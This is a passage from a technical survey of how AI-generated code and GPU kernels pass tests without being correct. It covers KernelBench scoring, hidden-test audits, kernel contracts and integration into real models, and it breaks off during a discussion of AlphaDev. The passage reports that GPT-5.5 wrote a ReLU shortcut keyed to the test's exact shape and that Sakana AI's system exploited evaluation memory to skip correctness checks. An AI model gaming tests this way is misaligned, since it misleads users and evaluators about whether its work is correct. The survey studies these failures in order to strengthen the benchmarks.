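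Smith and colleagues also found that cutting a patch down to its necessary edits does not reduce overfitting. Minimization removes edits that contribute nothing to passing the tests or to speed, but it keeps a wrong edit if that edit makes the tests pass. Generated tests can catch some of these cases. Yang (2017) used them to look for crashes and memory errors, and filtered out 321 of 427 overfitted patches (75%).

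Patches by language models are wrong much less often. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarizes two studies of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported on GitHub. In the first, an average of 7.8% of the test-passing patches from three systems were incorrect. In the second, 12.75% of 251 patches by an agent using the older model GPT-4 were incorrect but passed. The bugs and tests differ from those in the 2015 study, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to better models.

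*SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 500 SWE-bench tasks and examined 100 patches that passed the original tests but failed the new ones. It classed 47% as logic errors and 35% as incomplete fixes, which handle the main case but miss edge conditions. The incomplete fixes are closer to having a hidden condition, because they work for a recognizable set of inputs. For 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests at first required details of one particular fix and could have rejected other valid ones.

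## AI-written GPU kernels that depend on the benchmark's input values

GEVO mutates code at random, so it can find gaps in a test suite only by trial and error. A language model that writes GPU kernels can often find them more easily because its prompt contains the code that generates the test inputs.

### How KernelBench scores a kernel

*KernelBench* gives a language model a reference program written in PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library, and asks for a faster version with the same output. Its 250 tasks consist of 100 single operations such as matrix multiplication, 100 short sequences of operations, and 50 complete neural networks. Each prompt includes the function `get_inputs`, which creates the test data. The benchmark's designers included it because the best kernel depends on the arrays' size and number format, but it also lets the model see how the test values are distributed.

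Scoring takes three steps:

1. Run the kernel and the reference program on five random inputs, all of the same shape.
2. Accept the kernel if all its outputs are close enough to the reference.
3. Time both versions over 100 runs and divide the reference's average time by the kernel's.

An output *y* is close enough to the reference value *r* if

|*y* − *r*| ≤ *τ* + *τ*|*r*|

where the tolerance *τ* is 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers.

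The designers chose five inputs after an experiment with 100 generated kernels. Fifty passed every test, whether they were run on five inputs or 100, and 19 gave wrong values every time. The other 31 did not compile, crashed or returned arrays of the wrong shape. No kernel passed some tests and failed others, so testing more inputs from the same distribution would have added little. But the models of the time matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks, so they may not have been skilled enough to find shortcuts that work only for one distribution.

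The sources describe that distribution differently. The example task in the KernelBench paper draws its values from a normal distribution. *KernelBench v0.1*, a Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab post about a revised version of the benchmark, calls this the default. According to *KernelBench-Verified*, the standard tests draw values uniformly between 0 and 1. The tasks in the next two examples use this uniform distribution.

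### A kernel that returns its input

The function max(*x*, 0), known as ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. For one of the benchmark's simplest tasks, which applies ReLU to a large array, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returns the array unchanged:

| *x* | Reference: max(*x*, 0) | Optimized: *x* | Can occur in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | yes |
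| −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | no |

The kernel is correct only if no input value is negative. The test array has 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, and none of its 1.6 billion numbers is negative, so the kernel passed with a 374-fold speedup. It would have failed on normally distributed values with mean zero, since even 20 such numbers have only a one in a million chance of including no negative ones.

The 374-fold speedup was itself suspicious. A real ReLU kernel has to read every number and write every result, which means moving about 12.9 gigabytes. The H200 processor used in this experiment can move 4.8 terabytes per second, so the job takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. To be 374 times slower than that, PyTorch would have to take a full second. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab measured about 7 milliseconds for PyTorch on the benchmark's ReLU task, even on an H100, which has less memory bandwidth. The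 lab recommends comparing fast kernels with hardware limits in this way. The comparison needs no new test inputs, but it can't detect a shortcut that saves only a modest amount of time.

GPT-5.5's kernel also contained a guard, but it checked the wrong condition. The code used the shortcut only if the array measured exactly 4,096 by 393,216, and otherwise ran a proper ReLU kernel. It would therefore have passed tests at other shapes. KernelBench-Verified treats this as deliberate cheating. Code alone can't establish intent, but the exact dimensions show that the model used get\_inputs.

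A guard that tests the real condition would have to check the sign of all 1.6 billion numbers. Reading them accounts for half of a ReLU kernel's memory traffic, so a correctly guarded version could be at most about twice as fast as a well-written ordinary kernel.

### Outputs smaller than the tolerance

Uniform inputs can also make a correctness check meaningless. Softmax turns a row of *N* numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1:

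*yᵢ* = exp(*xᵢ*) / (exp(*x*₁) + … + exp(*x_N*))

If every softmax input *x* lies between 0 and 1, each exponential lies between 1 and 2.72. A row of *N* exponentials therefore sums to at least *N*, so no output exceeds 2.72/*N*. The benchmark's softmax task has rows of 393,216 numbers, which limits the outputs to about 0.000007. This is far below the tolerance of 0.0001, so a kernel that writes only zeros passes, as Martínez and Sorensen (2026) point out in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*. They also got two other faulty kernels accepted, one that skipped half the outputs and one that stored every result one place too far to the right.

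The all-zero kernel would fail on rows of 1,000 numbers, whose outputs average 0.001. Longer rows have smaller outputs, so enlarging a task can weaken this check. The Stanford lab enlarged many tasks because some had run so briefly that the fixed time needed to start a kernel made up most of the measurement.

Tightening the tolerance would make the check reject more correct kernels, and it already rejects some. Martínez and Sorensen submitted a textbook matrix multiplication whose result differed from PyTorch's by as much as 53.5, only because it added the products in a different order and so accumulated different rounding errors. A more careful summation method reduced the difference to about 0.03.

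KernelBench-Verified uses a looser tolerance of 0.001 for this reason. At 0.0001, GPT-5.5 would solve 83% of single-operation tasks instead of 99%, but its average speedup would rise from 0.90 to 1.25. The average rises because the stricter check mostly removes kernels that add up many numbers, which tend to be slow.

### Four input distributions

For KernelBench-Verified, which appeared in July 2026, researchers at Meta and Stanford tested seven models: GPT-5.5, three versions of Anthropic's Claude (Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6), two of Google's Gemini (3 Flash and 3.1 Pro) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Each model wrote five kernels per task, and the fastest correct one counted. To be correct, a kernel had to pass with four versions of the inputs:

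| Input values | What the test is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary errors |
| Multiplied by 3 | Overflow in exponentials, and rounding errors that grow with the values |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | Underflow in logarithms, and division by a very small variance |
| Multiplied by −1 | Shortcuts that work only for positive numbers |

The negated inputs exposed the most failures, including the ReLU shortcut. The scaled inputs exposed subtler faults. One of GPT-5.5's kernels computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This takes one pass over the data instead of two, but it loses precision when the two terms are large and nearly equal. For the numbers 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002, the true variance is 0.67. With seven significant digits, roughly the precision of 32-bit numbers, the formula gives 1,002,002 − 1,002,001 = 1. The kernel's error was below 0.0001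 on the original inputs and 0.236 on the tripled ones. The kernel avoids the second pass by using a formula that is inaccurate for some inputs, so it has a hidden condition even if the model never meant to exploit the test.

On 29 of the 250 tasks (11.6%), at least one of the seven models wrote a kernel that passed the original test but failed a hidden one. The same happened on six more tasks that were also strongly affected by a change of baseline, described below, for a total of 35 (14%). Of these, 26 were single operations. Because a task counts if any model failed, the rate for a single model is at most 14% and probably lower. The counts also include numerical faults like the variance formula, so they overstate how often models wrote outright shortcuts.

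The researchers excluded three badly chosen tasks because their correct output is zero for every input. One of them takes the largest number in each row and then subtracts the mean of that single number, which leaves zero. GPT-5.5 detected the constant output and wrote kernels that return zeros for all three tasks, with speedups of 34 to 235 times. These kernels have no hidden condition because they are correct for any input.

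### Shortcuts that all four distributions miss

None of the four tests would catch the softmax kernel that outputs all zeros if the rows are as long as in Martínez and Sorensen's version, because every correct output stays below about 0.00005 even when the inputs are tripled.

The 453 fast kernels in the audit mentioned at the start had passed all four tests. After manual review, the researchers classed four of them as genuine shortcuts. One, by Kimi K2.6, computes the hinge loss, which measures how far predictions *p* are from targets *t* of +1 or −1 by averaging max(0, 1 − *p* · *t*). The reference program gives each column of predictions its own target, but the kernel gives each row one instead, which made it 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch.

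Suppose the targets are +1 and −1, and both rows of predictions are +1, −1. Every prediction is right, so the reference returns 0. The kernel compares the whole first row with +1 and the whole second row with −1, so it counts half the predictions as wrong and returns 1.

The tests missed this because their predictions and targets were random and independent. The average loss over a billion such pairs is almost the same however the kernel matches predictions to targets. Multiplying the values by a constant doesn't change this, because they remain independent. The kernel fails when predictions depend on the targets, as they should in real use.

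Another of the four, GPT-5.5's kernel for running products, is harder to judge. It multiplies along a row of 32,768 numbers and stops once the product is exactly zero, leaving zeros in the remaining places. This is correct for all finite inputs, because zero times any finite number is zero. The result would be wrong only if an infinity or NaN came later in the row. One of the automated judges incorrectly wrote that the kernel would fail for values of 1 or more.

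The kernel's speed depends on the test values. These are between 0 and 1, so their product becomes too small to represent after about 150 steps, and the kernel skips nearly all the work. With growth rates close to 1, it would have to go through the whole row, and its 4.3-fold speedup would probably shrink or disappear. The hidden tests can't reveal this benefit condition because the researchers timed kernels only on the original inputs.

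The researchers left the test inputs and exact dimensions out of the prompt and asked for new kernels for the four affected tasks. None of the new kernels contained the old shortcut. This suggests that the models had used that information, although four tasks are too few to show how well leaving it out works in general.

### The faster baseline

Under the original scoring, GPT-5.5's kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. Under KernelBench-Verified, that average fell to 0.88, which was still the highest of the seven models. The other six ranged from 0.47 to 0.80. Most of GPT-5.5's drop came from a PyTorch setting rather than from wrong answers.

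Nvidia's recent processors have a mode called TF32, which multiplies 32-bit matrices much faster by first rounding the numbers to fewer digits. PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code, but KernelBench measured PyTorch with the mode off. A generated kernel could look fast just by calling Nvidia's library with the mode on, but this speedup would benefit only users who hadn't already turned it on themselves. KernelBench-Verified turned TF32 on for the reference program.

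For single operations, the hidden tests lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the faster baseline lowered it further to 0.90. For sequences of operations, which often include a matrix multiplication, the faster baseline alone lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it to 0.85. The hidden tests would have reduced the overall figure of 1.43 only to about 1.3 if they made no difference for complete networks.

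Although the average speedup was below 1, GPT-5.5's kernels still beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks, so a user who timed both versions and kept the faster one would save time overall. One of them, for a smooth variant of ReLU, passed all four tests, ran 8.5 times as fast as PyTorch and used about half the memory.

Memory can impose a benefit condition of its own. The researchers measured peak memory, the largest amount that a program reserves at any one time. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% needed more of it than PyTorch did. The model saved memory on most of the simple tasks but on few of the complex ones:

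| Tasks | GPT-5.5 used less memory than PyTorch |
|---|---|
| Single operations | 82% |
| Sequences of operations | 64% |
| Complete networks | 36% |

A kernel that is faster but needs more memory is an improvement only when enough memory is available. If other programs share the processor, or the user processes more data at once, the faster kernel may run out of memory where the original would have finished, so having enough memory is then a validity condition as well.

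### The AI CUDA Engineer

An episode in February 2025 had already shown how misleading the benchmark's scores could be. The Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used several language models to propose kernels and an evolutionary search to improve them. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 KernelBench tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those 186. A few kernels were more than 50 times as fast as PyTorch. The researchers used the tasks unchanged, although another group had already filtered out trivial and abnormal ones.

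A Twitter user who tested the kernels then helped Sakana AI discover that its system had cheated. According to the company, the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check. The technical report says this happened in "a small percentage of cases". The public statement, which Halfacree (2025) reproduces in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, says "a number of cases" and adds that the system could also find exploits in the tasks themselves. Sakana AI apologized and promised to revise its results.

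Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes a common exploit of this kind, in which the kernel computes nothing and returns memory where the reference program has just left the correct answer. Such a kernel works only when the test runs the reference program first, much as the evolved "oscillator" worked only near a computer whose signal it picked up. Other high scores on the benchmark came from exploiting the timing code.

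In a September 2025 follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues ran a new version of the system on the benchmark's 200 simpler tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13. When they removed 88 tasks they considered contaminated, the average fell to 1.49. Sakana AI's announcement page now shows this paper's abstract instead of the original claims.

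Hidden conditions explain at most part of the drop from 3.13 to 1.49. Some of the 88 tasks had outputs that stayed close to zero or barely changed with the input, which makes shortcuts possible. But for about 60 of them, the only objection, raised by a language model, was that the reference program did unnecessary work. In one, the reference multiplies by a full matrix whose off-diagonal entries are all zero. A kernel that multiplies each row by the corresponding diagonal entry gives the same result 51 times as fast. The paper presents this as an example of cheating, but the kernel is correct for any ordinary numbers, and the speedup mostly reflects a wasteful reference.

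The paper also introduced a benchmark, robust-kbench, which checks each kernel with several sets of network weights and several input configurations, and includes the backward computations needed for training. The best kernels for forward computations were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. Lange and colleagues had optimized speed for one input shape per task. When they tried three of the tasks at new shapes, the kernels for two of them lost some of their speed advantage.

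### Why the tests vary values but not shapes

All four of KernelBench-Verified's input distributions use the same shapes. The researchers regard fixed dimensions as legitimate specialization, because efficient kernels depend on them. One of GPT-5.5's kernels has a loop that always runs 64 times, once for each channel of the data. Because this number is fixed at compile time, the compiler can write out all 64 steps and keep the intermediate values in registers. The kernel is 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Testing it with 100 channels would penalize a standard technique. By contrast, the researchers see no legitimate reason to assume that all inputs are positive.

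The prompt doesn't support such a sharp distinction. For the ReLU task, a single line of get\_inputs specifies both the input's dimensions and the uniform distribution its values are drawn from. If a restriction counts as stated because it appears in the prompt, then returning the input unchanged would also count as specialization.

A better argument for the distinction is that programmers usually know the shapes of their arrays, which the network's design determines, and that a kernel can check them with almost no extra computation. Programmers seldom know that every value will be positive, and checking this takes a pass over the whole array. There are exceptions on both sides. For example, pixel brightness is never negative, so a kernel could safely leave out a ReLU that comes directly after the pixels are loaded.

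Assumptions about input shape are harmless only if somebody enforces them. The 64-channel kernel silently ignores any channels beyond the 64th. Another kernel from the audit assumes that each vector has 128 entries, as in the test, but the reference program's default is 512. A user who went back to the default would get wrong results without an error message. These are the two kernels that manual review cleared, and tests at a fixed shape can't distinguish them from kernels that refuse to run at other sizes.

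A test could instead try other shapes and accept either the right answer or a clear error. Programmers could then specialize a kernel as much as they liked, provided it checked its precondition. The ReLU kernel would pass this test because it switches to correct code at every other shape, so catching it would still require negative inputs.

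## AI-written GPU kernels outside the tested shapes, number formats and special values

A kernel that gives correct results for all the ordinary values in a test can still fail at another shape, in another number format, on an infinity or on another chip. The usual benchmark check would not reveal these failures, because it covers one shape, one number format and one random seed, as *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* points out.

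### Leftover elements

A GPU kernel usually splits an array into blocks of a fixed size and assigns each block to a group of threads. Leftover elements need extra code, as in the superoptimizer's summing loop. That loop read past the end of the array, but a kernel can also stop short. Suppose it adds up a row in blocks of four and calculates the number of blocks by dividing the length by four and rounding down:

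| Numbers in the row | Blocks | Kernel's total | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 2 | 36 | 36 |
| 1 to 10 | 2 | 36 | 55 |
| 1 to 12 | 3 | 78 | 78 |

In the second case, the kernel never reads 9 or 10. KernelBench's softmax task would not expose a fault like this because its rows have 393,216 numbers, which is a multiple of every common block size.

Rounding up can turn this fault into a subtler one. If the kernel fills the empty places in the last block with zeros, the total is still right, since zeros add nothing. But a kernel that finds the largest number with the same zero padding returns 0 for a row of ten negative numbers. It fails only when the length isn't a multiple of the block size and every number in the row is negative. Testing new lengths with values between 0 and 1 misses this, as does testing negative values at the original length, so a test has to change both the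 length and the values at once.

### Running totals, NaNs and repeated runs

The common 16-bit floating-point format has 11 significant binary digits, so it can't represent odd numbers above 2,048. A 16-bit running total that grows by 1 at a time stops at 2,048, because 2,049 rounds back down. A kernel that adds up 4,096 ones this way returns 2,048. Keeping the total in 32 bits avoids the problem, even if the inputs are 16-bit.

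A kernel can lose non-finite values (infinities and NaNs) even without any rounding. Every greater-than comparison with a NaN is false, so a kernel that finds the maximum by replacing its current value whenever the next is greater will skip a NaN. For the row [3, NaN, 5], it returns 5, whereas PyTorch returns NaN.

Results can also differ between runs on identical inputs, because threads may add numbers in a different order each time, which can change the rounding.

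Some kernels save time by writing every result to the same memory, so calling the kernel on a second input overwrites the first result. These kernels work correctly only if the caller has finished with each result before making the next call. A test that checks each result before making the next call meets this condition, so it doesn't detect the fault.

### An audit of 2,638 accepted kernels

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, counted such failures in a public collection of 8,920 examples for training Dr. Kernel, a system that writes GPU kernels. Each example ends in a kernel that replaces one PyTorch module, written in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programming. They narrowed the collection down in four steps:

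| Kernels kept | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Those for seven classes of operation, such as matrix multiplication, softmax and sums | 5,786 | 3,134 |
| Those with a recorded speedup above zero | 164 | 2,970 |
| Those whose reference program takes floating-point inputs | 51 | 2,919 |
| Those without compiler or test-environment errors | 281 | 2,638 |

The second step is a proxy for acceptance, because the collection doesn't record separately whether a kernel passed its correctness check. The proxy seems reasonable, since an older version of KernelBench's check accepted 2,472 of the 2,638 kernels (93.7%) when Shah and Shrestha ran it with a tolerance of 0.01.

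Their own verifier has twelve checks, which they call gates. Two of them, on gradients and on hardware limits, had nothing to examine in this collection. The percentages below leave out kernels to which a check did not apply:

| What the kernel must do | Failed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Produce NaNs and infinities where the reference does | 868 | 34.2% |
| Give the right values for varied inputs, including zeros and very large or small numbers | 608 | 23.6% |
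| Give the right values at other shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
| Keep a 32-bit running total for 16-bit inputs | 352 | 13.8% |
| Keep rounding error within a bound when the order of a sum changes | 351 | 13.7% |
| Work in one 32-bit and two 16-bit formats | 287 | 11.3% |
| Treat numbers extremely close to zero as the reference does | 238 | 9.3% |
| Handle an input designed to expose a bad order of summation | 136 | 5.3% |
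| Give identical output in five runs | 126 | 4.9% |
| Leave the output on the same device as the input | 45 | 1.8% |

Where a check needs a tolerance, Shah and Shrestha derive it from the arithmetic. For a sum of *N* numbers they allow an error of about

4 · *ε* · √*N* · (size of the numbers)

where *ε* is the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the format. For 4,096 numbers of size 1 in 32-bit format, this comes to 0.00003. They also resolved doubtful cases in the kernel's favour, for example by not counting any input that the reference program itself couldn't handle.

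Of the 2,638 kernels, 1,639 (62.1%) failed at least one check. A narrower group of 1,043 (39.5%) failed in a way that no choice of tolerance could excuse:

| Failure that involves no tolerance | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Lost or altered NaNs and infinities | 868 |
| Different output in repeated runs | 126 |
| No successful run at all | 62 |
| Results that share memory | 25 |
| GPU error during the checks | 16 |

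The rows add up to more than 1,043 because some kernels failed in several ways. One of the kernels with shared memory was a matrix multiplication with a recorded speedup of 4.04 times, which Shah and Shrestha attribute to memory reuse.

The new verifier rejected 1,487 of the 2,472 kernels (60%) that KernelBench's older check accepted. Only 14 kernels passed the verifier but failed KernelBench's check. With KernelBench's tolerance tightened to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers, 1,263 kernels still passed its check but failed the verifier.

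### Whether a lost NaN should count

The 39.5% depends heavily on one check, which puts NaNs and infinities in the input. Whoever wrote the kernel may never have meant to support those values. Without this check, the number of kernels that fail regardless of tolerance drops from 1,043 to 229, or from 39.5% to 8.7%. The broader failure rate, which includes failures that depend on a tolerance, drops from 62.1% to 42.9%.

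Shah and Shrestha reply that each of these kernels is meant as a drop-in replacement for a specific PyTorch module, so the module defines the correct behaviour. If the module propagates a NaN and the kernel returns an ordinary number, the kernel has changed the operation, even if somebody considers the change an improvement. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *KernelMutate* that a few comparison tests may not check everything a replacement must do.

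The reply is right about full equivalence, but users mostly care about the conditions their own program will run under. A finished model serving requests may never produce a non-finite value, but during training a NaN is often the first sign of a fault. Shah and Shrestha's own kernels produced NaNs twice during development, once because an exponent overflowed and once because a drifting parameter made the model's state blow up around step 250. They noticed both faults because the NaNs reached the output. A kernel that replaced the NaNs with ordinary numbers would have let training continue on corrupted data.

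The 39.5% figure is better for someone who trains models, and 8.7% is closer for someone whose inputs are always finite. But 8.7% is too low for the second user if the shapes vary, because it leaves out kernels whose values at a new shape are wrong by more than a set tolerance. Of the 420 kernels that failed the shape check, at least 40 rejected a new shape outright, which is usually better than returning a wrong answer.

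A second collection had a different pattern of faults. Shah and Shrestha tested 213 kernels from Sakana AI's archive, written in Nvidia's GPU programming language CUDA, that the company's system had marked correct. All 213 failed at least one check, mostly because they support only 32-bit numbers by design. Excluding these precision failures, 43 (20.2%) failed, 37 of them on new shapes. None failed by losing NaNs or infinities, the most common fault in the first collection, so that fault may have more to do with Triton code than with AI-written kernels in general. The two collections also contain different operations, which could explain part of the difference.

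### Four defences of the verifier

Shah and Shrestha expected critics to say that their verifier was simply too strict, and they offer four kinds of evidence against this.

They first ran seven kernels of their own through the same checks. All seven passed, but this is limited evidence because they had used six of them to set the tolerances, and the shape check applied to only one. The exercise did expose a fault in one kernel, which never compared the number of channels in its input with the number in its weights. They added the missing check to both the kernel and its reference program.

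They then added errors of known size to correct results. Each tolerance was larger than the rounding error of a correct kernel and smaller than the error of a wrong one, although for one check the margin was only a factor of 1.2.

For the third defence, they compared their copy of KernelBench's check with the benchmark's own code, and the two agreed on 98.5% of 1,030 kernels. This supports the comparison between KernelBench's check and the new verifier, but it doesn't show that the new verifier's rejections are right.

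For the fourth defence, Shah and Shrestha examined by hand 31 kernels that KernelBench's check had accepted and their verifier had rejected. They judged 16 to be broken outright and eight to have real faults that depend on the tolerance, and they discarded seven as out of scope. One of the 16 returned NaN for an ordinary input of one million. The seven discarded cases suggest that some of the 1,487 disputed rejections would also prove to be out of scope. The sample can't be used to estimate what share, because it deliberately covered every kind of failure and predates some of the filters.

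The results also held with an older version of PyTorch. Of 300 kernels retested with it, 245 passed the same filters, and 68.6% of those failed at least one check.

### Kernel Contracts

The twelve checks implement a proposal from *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, April 2026). *Kernel Contracts* argues that disputes about whether a kernel is correct often can't be settled because nobody has written down what the kernel is supposed to compute. In the paper, a contract is a short structured document with eight parts: an identifier, a scope, a precondition, a postcondition, a tolerance, a reference computation, a measurement procedure and a description of what a violation looks like.

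The precondition can cover the number format, the shape, the range of values, and the software version and compiler flags. For FlashAttention-3, the successor to FlashAttention-2, Veit writes a contract on numerical accuracy whose main parts are:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Precondition | FP8 (8-bit) or BF16 (16-bit) inputs, all finite, with vectors of length 64, 128 or 256 |
| Tolerance | Relative error of 0.5% for FP8 and 0.1% for BF16 |
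| Reference | The same computation in 32-bit arithmetic |
| Measurement | 1,024 random inputs for each configuration |

Because the precondition requires finite inputs, a kernel that loses NaNs can satisfy this contract. Veit covers NaNs in a separate contract, which lets a kernel pass them on, mask them in a documented way or raise an error. A kernel violates that contract only if it replaces NaNs without documenting it. Many of the 868 kernels in the audit might have satisfied such a contract with one more sentence of documentation.

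A separate contract for shapes requires the kernel to raise an error at any length other than 64, 128 or 256. The test tries neighbouring lengths such as 63 and 65. A kernel that returns a wrong result at length 96 without an error violates the contract.

Veit requires tolerances to be based on the number format and the operation, not on the measured error of an existing kernel, because that kernel would then pass automatically. The principle is sound, but Veit doesn't show how FP8's rounding error of 6.25% leads to a tolerance of 0.5%, and calls the tolerance in one of the training contracts a placeholder. Veit also requires each contract to come with a deliberately faulty kernel that passes basic tests, to confirm that the contract's own test can catch it.

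Two of the three case studies show how much the chip can matter. They use an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who ran 87,840 variants of machine-learning models on five processors and compared the outputs with those of Nvidia's H200:

| Processor | Models whose output disagreed with the H200 |
|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | 0.2% |
| Intel MAX 1100 | 0.4% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 5.1% |
| Apple M4 Pro | 14.1% |

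On the Huawei processor, an operation that converts between number formats silently used a less precise format than the program requested, which Veit classes as a violation of the contract on precision. On the AMD processor, about 1,700 attempts to read outside an array returned a value, while Nvidia's and Intel's software raised an error. A program that relies on this error to catch bad indices therefore works on Nvidia and Intel but silently goes wrong on AMD. Dividing a positive integer by zero returned 4,294,967,295 on Nvidia, 0 on Apple, and the original number plus one on AMD.

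These operations came with the processors' standard software, so the percentages don't measure how often AI-written kernels fail on a new chip. But they show that the environment a kernel runs in can change its result even if the kernel's own code is correct.

The third case study, on Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer, is less convincing. Veit treats the episode as a failure to test other shapes, but the system had also exploited the evaluation code, and most of the tasks that Lange and colleagues later excluded had other problems.

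A contract states a hidden condition only if its author thinks of it. The twelve classes help the author remember common omissions, but somebody still has to write the precondition for each kernel and run the tests. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies contracts to the validators that accept or reject generated kernels.

### A softmax kernel that read uninitialized memory

The version of the GPU's software can determine whether a faulty kernel crashes or passes. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel that the company's AI agent wrote for a KernelBench task ending in a softmax. On AMD's MI300X, the kernel seemed to run 104.89 times as fast as PyTorch.

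The kernel stored a row of 16,384 four-byte numbers in shared memory, a small, fast memory that a group of threads can use together. This filled all 65,536 available bytes. It also declared two arrays of 32 numbers for intermediate results, which put it 256 bytes over the limit. Reads and writes to these arrays accessed uninitialized memory. ROCm 6, AMD's software for running GPU programs, allowed this without a warning, and the kernel returned garbage after 0.020 milliseconds.

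The garbage passed the correctness check for the same reason that Martínez and Sorensen's all-zero softmax kernel did. The correct outputs average about 0.00006, far below the tolerance of 0.001.

Wafer's engineers became suspicious because the kernel ran in 0.020 milliseconds, far too little time for the chip to perform the about 34 billion multiplications the task requires. They reran it with their existing safeguards on ROCm 6.4, and it still passed. On ROCm 7 it crashed immediately, because the newer version rejects requests for too much shared memory. The kernel didn't compute the right answer on either version, so it needed the older version only to pass the test.

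The company has since added a check that runs a kernel several times on the same input and requires bit-identical results. This catches the faulty kernel even on ROCm 6.4, because the contents of uninitialized memory change between runs. The engineers also clear cached memory between runs, since leftover data could otherwise make the faulty kernel return the same result each time.

Such a check still accepts a kernel that always writes zeros. It may also reject sound kernels whose threads add numbers in a varying order. Veit cites two PyTorch operations whose results vary by up to 0.000003 and 0.000005 between runs on an H100. Forcing repeatable results can also reduce throughput, by up to 37.9% in the part of FlashAttention-3 that computes gradients.

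### Kernels inside real models

Newer benchmarks take their test conditions from real models. Nvidia's SOL-ExecBench has 235 problems from 124 models, with 3,957 input shapes in total. Its website checks every submitted kernel on all the shapes listed for its problem. This catches kernels that fail at any listed shape, but not those that fail only at other shapes. Reading the code to find such failures is seldom practical. The kernels that the agents in *CompoundingKernel* (2026) wrote for this benchmark have a median length of about 7,000 lines. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that draws its problems from recorded production traffic, with plans to update them as that traffic changes.

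In *FastKernels*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran AI-written kernels inside complete models. They recorded 11 models as they ran, including language models, image generators and an object detector, and collected the 132 operations these models used. They then asked five AI agents to write faster kernels for these operations than those already in production software. Four agents succeeded, with average speedups of 1.6 to 6.6 times, depending on the agent and the size of the operation.

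The researchers then inserted the winning kernels into the models. Each agent had produced two sets, one with every kernel optimized separately and one with the larger kernels built on top of the finished smaller ones. Five agents with two sets each, tested in 11 models, gave 110 combinations. Only 22 of these (20%) ran correctly without changes.

The share of faulty kernels could be well below 80%, because a single bad kernel can break a whole model. If a model receives ten new kernels and each has an independent 15% chance of breaking it, the model will fail about 80% of the time.

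Two causes accounted for 86% of the cases in which Oliaro and colleagues could identify why a kernel had to be removed. Some kernels crashed on shapes that the separate tests had never produced. The recording contained 12.4 million calls with 87,700 distinct combinations of operation and input description, but the separate tests used only 582 of these (0.7%). Other kernels conflicted with the compiler that production software uses to speed up a whole model. For instance, some called C++ code that the compiler couldn't analyze, and others hard-coded a batch size that varies in use.

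A few sets of kernels passed every separate check and still corrupted the model's output. One made the image generator FLUX produce nothing but textures, and another led to NaNs in Oasis, a model that simulates a virtual world. The researchers ran each production model a second time with its original kernels and measured how much the outputs varied, to distinguish this corruption from harmless rounding differences.

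Whether a kernel works can also depend on the other kernels it uses. Among the agents' winning kernels for complete layers, 26 of 71 (37%) stopped giving correct results when the production versions of the smaller kernels they used were replaced with the same agent's own. When the agents rewrote the layers with their smaller kernels already in place, they produced 80 correct winners, compared with the 45 that still worked after the swap.

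The speedups also shrank. After the researchers removed the kernels that broke a model, the models' average speed ranged from 0.96 to 1.25 times that of the production versions. The object detector gained the most, reaching 2.2 times its production speed, and the new kernels made up most of its running time. Language models stayed within 6% of their original speed. A fast kernel helps little if the program spends most of its time elsewhere, so *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* measures the share of a model's running time that such kernels can affect.

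How an agent works may matter more than its speed on standalone tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, matched or beat an agent called KDA on those tests. KDA uses the same Claude model but adds planning and review. When kernels were optimized separately and those that broke a model were removed, all 11 models worked with KDA's kernels but only six worked with Claude Code's. Before any kernels were removed, KDA's sets worked in only four of the 11 models in one case and six in another.

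## Algorithms and heuristics found by AI search

For several well-known AI-found algorithms, the researchers worked out the condition under which each one is valid and published it with the result. These algorithms go wrong only if someone reuses them and ignores that condition. AI searches have also produced heuristics, or rules of thumb, for tasks such as packing and scheduling. A heuristic usually gives a valid answer on any workload (the mix of jobs or data it handles), but it may beat older rules on only some.

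### AlphaDev's sorting routine

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi et al., 2023) presents AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that builds programs one processor instruction at a time. It learns by trial and error, with higher rewards for programs that are correct and either short or fast. Its routine for sorting three values uses 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human routine, and its routine for sorting five uses 42 instead of 46.

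The human routine for three values A, B and C makes three comparisons and swaps any pair that is in the wrong order. It first compares B with C, then A with C, then A with B. AlphaDev changed what the last two comparisons compute:

| Position | Human routine | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| First | min(A, B, C) | min(A, B) |
| Second | max(min(A, C), B) | max(min(A, C), B) |
| Third | max(A, C) | max(A, C) |

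After the first comparison, B is never larger than C, so C can't be smaller than both of the others. Leaving C out of the minimum saves an instruction. With the values 2, 3, 1, the two versions give:

| | Values before the last two comparisons | Human routine | AlphaDev |
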